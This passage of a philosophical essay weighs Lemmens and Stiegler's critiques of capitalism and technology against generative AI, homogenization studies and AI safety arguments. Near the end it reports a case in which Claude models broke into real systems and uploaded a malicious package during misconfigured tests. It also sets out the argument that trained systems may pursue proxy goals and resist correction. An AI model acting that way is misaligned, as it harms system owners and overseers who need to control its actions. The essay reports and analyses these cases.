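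Lemmens states his disagreement with Stiegler most clearly in the reply. Stiegler opposes the tendencies of present capitalism that destroy knowledge, whereas Lemmens opposes "capitalism *as such*". But Lemmens also says that technology is "originally proletarianizing" and that the class struggle alone cannot explain technology's power over people. If so, a cooperative's software could deskill its members just as a corporation's does. Lemmens does not compare similar technologies under different owners, which he would need to do to show that ending capitalism would help.

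He also rejects Milberry's call for democratic control of technology unless it comes with a radical critique of capitalism. In *Technological mediation and power* (2015), he and his co-authors argued that workers resist by subverting the process of production itself. Lemmens quotes that article's claim that industry has no incentive to democratize innovation except the market or "public institutional force". The article thereby concedes that public institutions can compel companies to do what they would not do voluntarily.

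### Generative AI and the general intellect

Lemmens wrote this before chatbots like ChatGPT arrived, but Marx's description fits them better than Negri's does. AI companies collect text and code that people wrote for their employers or as volunteers, and use it to adjust a model's numerical settings until it predicts such text well. The companies then own the models and rent them out. A programmer who spent ten years answering strangers' questions on a forum may now pay a monthly subscription for software that gives similar answers.

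Negri's designer could bargain because her employer could not find her abilities elsewhere. A good enough copy of her knowledge takes that advantage away, even though she still has the knowledge herself. Similarly, weavers still knew how to weave after the power loom arrived, but it lowered the price of their skill and gave later generations less reason to learn it.

Negri could reply that some companies publish their models for anyone to download. A freelancer who runs one on her own computer has a means of production that no employer can take from her. This is a gain, and it may let some people work without an employer. But she still depends on a company to publish the next version, because training a large model costs far more than freelancers or volunteers can usually raise.

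In *Beyond the schism*, Pasquinelli defends a "labor theory of automation" that would explain why ordinary conversation and office work are so valuable for building machines. According to the theory, machines develop by capturing the way people already divide up and coordinate their work, not by applying science from above. *Machine, organism and language* (2026) similarly cites the Italian philosopher Ferruccio Rossi-Landi, who compared making sentences with making things and saw the computer as the culmination of the mechanization of both. The theory fits the material AI companies use, such as a forum discussion in which one person reports a fault, a second suggests a cause and a third corrects the suggestion. It explains less about the mathematics and the chips, which owe a good deal to scientists.

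Stiegler would have underestimated these systems. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* (2024) reports that he held machine-produced text to be "always identically repeatable" and entirely predictable by calculation. But chatbots usually give different answers to the same question, because the software picks each word partly at random, and some of what AI systems produce is new to everyone. The Marxist argument is stronger without his claim, since models that could only repeat old text would threaten fewer people's jobs.

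Wikipedia and free software are the most direct test of Lemmens's hopes, because volunteers made both and AI companies have used both. Fast Company Middle East describes Wikipedia as a thriving volunteer organization, although the vast majority of its users contribute neither work nor money. These users do no harm, since reading an article does not use it up, and some later become editors. But people who get their answer from a chatbot may never visit the site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human visits had fallen roughly 8 per cent in a year, and named generative AI and social media as causes. That April, it had reported that the bandwidth used to download images and video had grown 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI. Neither figure shows that editors are leaving, but the foundation has higher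 costs while fewer potential editors and donors see its pages.

AI tools have both helped and harmed curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In autumn 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and his colleagues fixed dozens of bugs that a security researcher had found with AI tools. In January 2026 Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for reports of security flaws, after people had sent in too many worthless ones written with AI. The difference probably depended largely on whether the sender could tell a real flaw from an invented one, the kind of knowledge Stiegler feared people would lose.

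Free software also shows the limits of change from below. Its founders foresaw that companies would take volunteers' work, and some wrote licences under which anyone who distributes a modified program must share its code. It is much less clear that such a licence covers a model trained on the code. Volunteers can write a licence, but they need courts to enforce it and may need legislators to extend it to such models.

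Later writers on digital capitalism also look for a position between optimism and despair. In *After After the Internet*, Terranova (2026) thinks that technology companies are using their networks for illiberal ends, and wants people to organize to prevent the worst outcomes. In a 2025 essay on Marx and AI, the philosopher Tim Christiaens looks to workers' control over technology. He thereby specifies who should decide, which Lemmens leaves vague in his questions. For example, employees could demand a say in whether their company trains a model on their emails, or in which tasks it automates.

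Volunteers have no employer to bargain with, but they sometimes have leverage. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation suspended a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles because editors objected so strongly. The editors had leverage because the site depends on their work, but they have none over a company that has already copied their articles.

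## AI risk as a matter of attention, diversity of thought and political economy

The work of Stiegler and Lemmens suggests three dangers in AI. Companies can use it to direct people's attention, people who rely on it may come to think alike, and a few owners decide what it is for. All three can arise even when machines work as intended, whereas AI safety researchers worry a great deal about machines that malfunction or disobey.

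### Attention and psychopower

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used "biopower" for the ways modern states manage bodies and populations, for example by drilling soldiers or vaccinating children. In his 2009 essay on Foucault, Lemmens explains why Stiegler thought that "psychopower", the power to influence what people want, had become more important. Twentieth-century capitalism came to depend more on consumption than on production, so companies had to produce consumers as well as goods, which they did through marketing.

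His usual example is Edward Bernays, an American pioneer of public relations who applied psychoanalysis to selling. In 1929 Bernays arranged for young women to smoke in New York's Easter parade to make cigarettes look like a sign of emancipation. In *Reframing the Technosphere*, Lemmens and Hui (2017) explain that Stiegler distinguishes desire, a lasting investment in something, from drive, which is closer to addiction. Someone who wants to play the cello well will practise for years, while someone who opens a video app out of boredom may not remember an hour later what she watched. Stiegler thinks marketing turns desire into drive.

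Stiegler thinks people always learn to pay attention with the help of some technique. He doesn't object to capturing attention as such, since a good novel does it too, but he thinks it matters who uses the technique and for what. He therefore describes a struggle between schools and the market over young people's minds. Foucault had treated the school mainly as a place of surveillance, where examinations discipline pupils. Stiegler replies that school must also have taught Foucault how to write his books criticizing it.

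The internet once seemed likely to help schools in this struggle. In 2009 Lemmens counted YouTube, Facebook and MySpace among promising developments, because their users could send as well as receive. By 2020 Stiegler thought such hopes had become dangerous illusions once people carried social networks on their phones.

Neither of them applied the idea to chatbots, but it fits some later events. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and said it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. In early 2026 the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. A runner who has spent months telling a chatbot about her bad knee and her marathon plans has given it far more information about herself than any magazine advertiser had.

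Stiegler probably overestimates how well marketing works. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reported that when eBay stopped buying search advertisements for its own name, almost all the visitors still came through ordinary search results. That is only one kind of advertisement, but it shows how easily a company can credit its advertising for a wish that people already had. The "global attention deficit disorder" that Lemmens mentions in his 2012 introduction is also a metaphor, not a diagnosis. There is much better evidence that apps take up people's time than that they change what people want.

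### Noodiversity and entropy

In *Noodiversity, technodiversity*, written during the first Covid lockdown, Stiegler identified diversity with the improbable, meaning whatever calculations from past data would not predict. For example, a music service that recommends what similar listeners liked will rarely suggest the odd record that might change someone's taste. He thought a society that eliminates such oddities copes badly with surprises because everyone responds to them with the same ideas.

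His best example is the stock-market crash of October 1987. When prices fell, trading programs sold shares, which pushed prices down further and made other programs sell. Each program may have been sensible by itself, but having so many similar ones was dangerous. According to Stiegler, the American authorities concluded that the programs needed to differ more.

Stiegler calls the loss of diversity "entropy", a term from physics. The entropy of a gas depends on how many arrangements of its molecules are compatible with its overall state. The total entropy of an isolated system never decreases, apart from tiny fluctuations. A hot cup of coffee in a cool room therefore cools to the temperature of the room, leaving no temperature difference that could be used to do work. Stiegler saw a similar process in the disappearance of local differences.

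In information theory, however, Stiegler's uniform society has low entropy. Claude Shannon defined the entropy of a set of possible messages as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each message. If people give four different answers to a question and each is equally common, the entropy is 2 bits. If 97 per cent of them give one answer and 1 per cent give each of the others, it falls to about 0.24 bits. Ecologists use the same formula to measure biodiversity, and a higher figure means more diversity.

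Lemmens and Hui, in *Apocalypse, Now! Peter Sloterdijk and Bernard Stiegler on the Anthropocene*, make matters worse by using both senses at once. They explain Stiegler's word "entropocene" as the worldwide exhaustion and ruin of economic, legal, psychological and other systems, then say that the accumulated entropy has become large enough to disrupt the Earth's geochemical processes. The first statement is an analogy, but the second is a claim about physics, and a poor explanation of climate change. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by slowing the escape of heat into space. The Earth is also not an isolated system, since it receives sunlight and radiates heat away. A data centre gives off about as much heat generating a thousand different poems as it does generating the same poem a thousand times.

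Shannon himself warned against this sort of borrowing in *The Bandwagon* (1956), where he said that exciting words like "entropy" would not solve the problems of other fields. Maël Montévil, a theoretical biologist who worked with Stiegler, is more careful than either Stiegler or Lemmens. In *Entropies and the Anthropocene crisis* (2021), he uses physical entropy only for matters such as the scattering of metals once concentrated in ores. He says it is insufficient for understanding living things and societies, and uses a separate concept, "anti-entropy", for the way they maintain and renew their organization.

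Lemmens's own contribution is to connect Stiegler's theory with Earth science. In *From Geocide to Geocare* (2020), he objects that Earth scientists describe the "technosphere", all the world's technology, as a physical system and leave out what people think and desire. In *Thermodynamics of the Technosphere* (2021), he also suggests, conversely, that Stiegler could learn from these scientists and from the "gradient theory" of Eric Schneider and Dorion Sagan. According to that theory, storms, organisms and perhaps economies arise because they even out differences in temperature, pressure or chemistry. Lemmens returns to thought in *Expanding the Noosphere and Re-elevating the Anthropos* (2024; abstract on PhilPeople). The "noosphere" is the sphere of thought, as the biosphere is the sphere of life. He presents Stiegler as wanting to turn the technosphere from a destructive system into a constructive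 one, and says that Stiegler concentrates on thinking because digital technology now largely conditions it.

He is right that a purely physical description leaves something out. Gradient theory might at best explain why industrial societies burn so much fuel, but it cannot explain why a class of students hands in thirty similar essays. In a 2015 lecture, Stiegler wanted the future economy to base value on negentropy, the opposite of entropy, but it is hard to imagine what unit it would be measured in. The claim about diversity is easier to test without the thermodynamics.

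### Do language models make people write alike?

On short tasks, using ChatGPT makes people's ideas more alike. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) examines an experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people who worked without it. Nine of the ChatGPT users, who had no contact with one another, called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

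Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. People with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks than people without it (by 0.27 standard deviations), but their ideas were much less diverse (by 0.86 standard deviations). Each person therefore has a good reason to use the tool, even though the group ends up with a narrower range of ideas.

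The sameness can also favour one culture over another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave writing tasks to 118 people in India and the United States. When Indian participants wrote about their favourite food or holiday, the software tended to suggest pizza and Christmas, and their writing became more like the Americans'. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that the sameness can affect even people who never use a chatbot, because they feel pressure to write like everybody else. That is plausible, but confirming it will take years of observation.

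The evidence is mixed. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) asked more than 800 people in over 40 countries to think of new uses for everyday objects. Participants first saw examples, some of them written by AI, and their answers then became examples for later participants. Groups that saw many AI examples produced more diverse ideas, though not better ones. However, participants saw the AI's ideas among several others, which is quite different from asking an AI for an answer.

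The way companies train the models is part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so a model learns to give the most typical reply. They also found a simple remedy: a user who asks for five jokes with their probabilities, instead of one joke, gets much more variety. In creative writing, this method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. So Stiegler was right that these systems favour the probable, but wrong if he thought that calculation must always do so.

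All these studies compare texts or ideas, mostly from tasks that take less than an hour. Noodiversity concerns what people know and how they reason, and two people who hand in the same paragraph from a chatbot may still disagree about almost everything. School textbooks and television news also made people more alike, and nobody has shown that chatbots have a larger effect. The results are a reason to worry about fields where everyone uses the same tool for the same decision, as the traders did in 1987.

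### Ownership and the direction of innovation

In 2020 Stiegler complained that a few platforms, based mainly in two countries, controlled the technology that was changing everyone's life. Lemmens and Hui explain his view that the market now brings out new products faster than societies can learn to live with them. In their 2017 article, Lemmens and Hui agree with Marxists that capitalism deserves more of the blame for the ecological crisis than "humanity" does. But they still want to study human beings as creatures who would depend on technology under any economic system.

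Owners decide a good deal, including whether a companion app encourages a lonely user to ring a friend or to keep typing. But new owners would not necessarily bring back variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver, although the models came from rival companies in both of the countries Stiegler discusses. A public laboratory that trained a model on the same texts by the same methods would probably get similar answers.

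But such a laboratory could choose different texts. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a free model trained on more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. A company would have little commercial reason to do that. So public money can add to the variety of languages and sources, even if it doesn't make each model less predictable.

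### Lemmens and AI safety

Lemmens does not appear to have published a position on AI safety or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). An author's note in the journal *Inference* lists human enhancement, transhumanism, psychedelics and the Anthropocene among his current interests, but not AI. His August 2024 lecture in memory of Stiegler, announced by *Technophany*, was about reading Stiegler after Covid. One can only infer his view of AI safety from his writing on related subjects.

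Lemmens's 2016 co-authored paper on whole-brain emulation sounds closest to the topic of AI risk. It begins with people's awareness that they will die and their attempts to leave something behind. It discusses what copying a brain into a computer would mean for the fear of death and what part the body would play, but it doesn't address whether such a copy could harm others.

Lemmens's 2015 chapter with the philosopher Vincent Blok, *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, is more useful. Responsible innovation is a movement, popular with European research funders, that asks innovators to consult the public and consider ethics early. Blok and Lemmens doubt that it can work in practice. For example, a start-up that openly discusses its plans with critics may lose its advantage over a competitor. They also object that the movement's supporters assume innovation means new technology,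 serves the economy and is good.

*Landscapes of Technological Thoughts*, a dialogue between Lemmens and Hui (2021), extends this criticism to philosophy. From the 1990s many philosophers of technology took an "empirical turn", studying particular devices instead of technology in general, and an "ethical turn" towards advising on values and design. Lemmens thinks both turns partly reflect the discipline's alignment with a "global neoliberal agenda" of innovation purely for profit. He also thinks philosophers who study one device at a time miss what technology does to the planet.

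He would probably say something similar about AI safety. Its researchers test particular models and advise on rules for them, and many work for the companies that sell the models. It is fair to worry that they will study how to release a product safely more readily than whether anyone should build it. But a test result can be correct regardless of who paid for it, and some people who worry about AI safety also oppose the industry's plans outright. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the many people who signed it.

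The main argument for their concern does not depend on who owns the technology. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour they like rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may learn something slightly different from what they meant, such as producing work that only looks finished. A cooperative or a ministry could make the same mistake in training as a company. Having more resources and not being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system more capable than its developers might resist correction, and they might notice too late. Critics doubt that systems will pursue goals so consistently, or that people would give them the means to do so, and nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is.

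### An obedient assistant and a break-in

Suppose every town council in a country uses the same AI assistant for planning decisions. It reads the applications, summarizes residents' objections and drafts a decision that the councillors nearly always like. It follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and stops when told to. After ten years, no councillor can read a flood-risk assessment without it.

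The assistant would pass most safety tests, because testers examine what the system does, and the change is in the councillors. Stiegler would say that they have lost the knowledge they need to govern. But they may have spent the time they saved talking to residents, which is also part of their job. Even so, if the assistant underestimates floods on clay soil, it will do so in every town, and no councillor will notice. AI safety researchers care about this too, since people cannot supervise a system whose work they don't understand. A safety test could measure this by planting errors in the assistant's drafts and counting how many the councillors catch.

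In the second case the AI system itself misbehaved. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, reported on four security tests in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to conceal their actions, but judged that they had discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

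Lemmens's approach can explain part of this. A company that is racing its competitors may check its test set-up less carefully. It also has a reason to reward models for finishing tasks, since customers pay for finished work, and a model trained that way may learn to ignore signs that it ought to stop. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by keeping the owner the same and changing what the training rewards, or by keeping the training the same and moving it to a public laboratory. If only the first change made the models more careful, the behaviour would depend directly on the training, and ownership would matter only through its influence on how developers train. Whatever the result, someone would still have to find out how to train a model to stop when it should.

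The two approaches mostly deal with different harms, but they conflict over some remedies. Lemmens admires free software and wants people to take control of their technology, which supports letting anyone download and modify a model. However, anyone who can modify a model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take back the copies. A safety researcher may therefore prefer that a few closely supervised companies keep the most capable models to themselves, which is the concentration of power Lemmens fears. This disagreement is hard to settle in general because it depends on how dangerous a particular model is and how far one trusts the supervisors.

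### Losing influence without a rogue machine

Some safety researchers have arrived at concerns close to Stiegler's and Lemmens's from a different starting point. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever seized power. They say that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems depended on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on songs and beliefs. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears.

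The losses can also reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who no longer pay much tax, and those companies can spend some of their profits on shaping public opinion. Any firm or country that keeps people in charge for their own sake may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and his colleagues think the result could be permanent and count it as an existential catastrophe.

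One objection is that people still have votes, property and laws, and could use them to stop the process while they are strong. Obedient AI systems could even warn them in time. The authors reply that a warning doesn't help much if acting on it alone would put anyone at too great a disadvantage. This difficulty is real, but it can sometimes be overcome, since countries have agreed on limits before, for example on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

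Stiegler and Kulveit's group both think that people need to take part in the systems that govern their lives. Stiegler thinks people who stop taking part lose knowledge, while Kulveit's group thinks they lose bargaining power, which can happen even if they keep all their skills. Kulveit's group does not blame capitalism alone, because two socialist states in an arms race would also be under pressure to replace slow human officials. The group proposes measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening the institutions through which people make decisions.

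The two accounts depend on each other here. A law could require elected councillors to approve every planning decision, so that developers and governments still had to deal with them. But the councillors could use that power well only if some of them could still read a flood-risk assessment.
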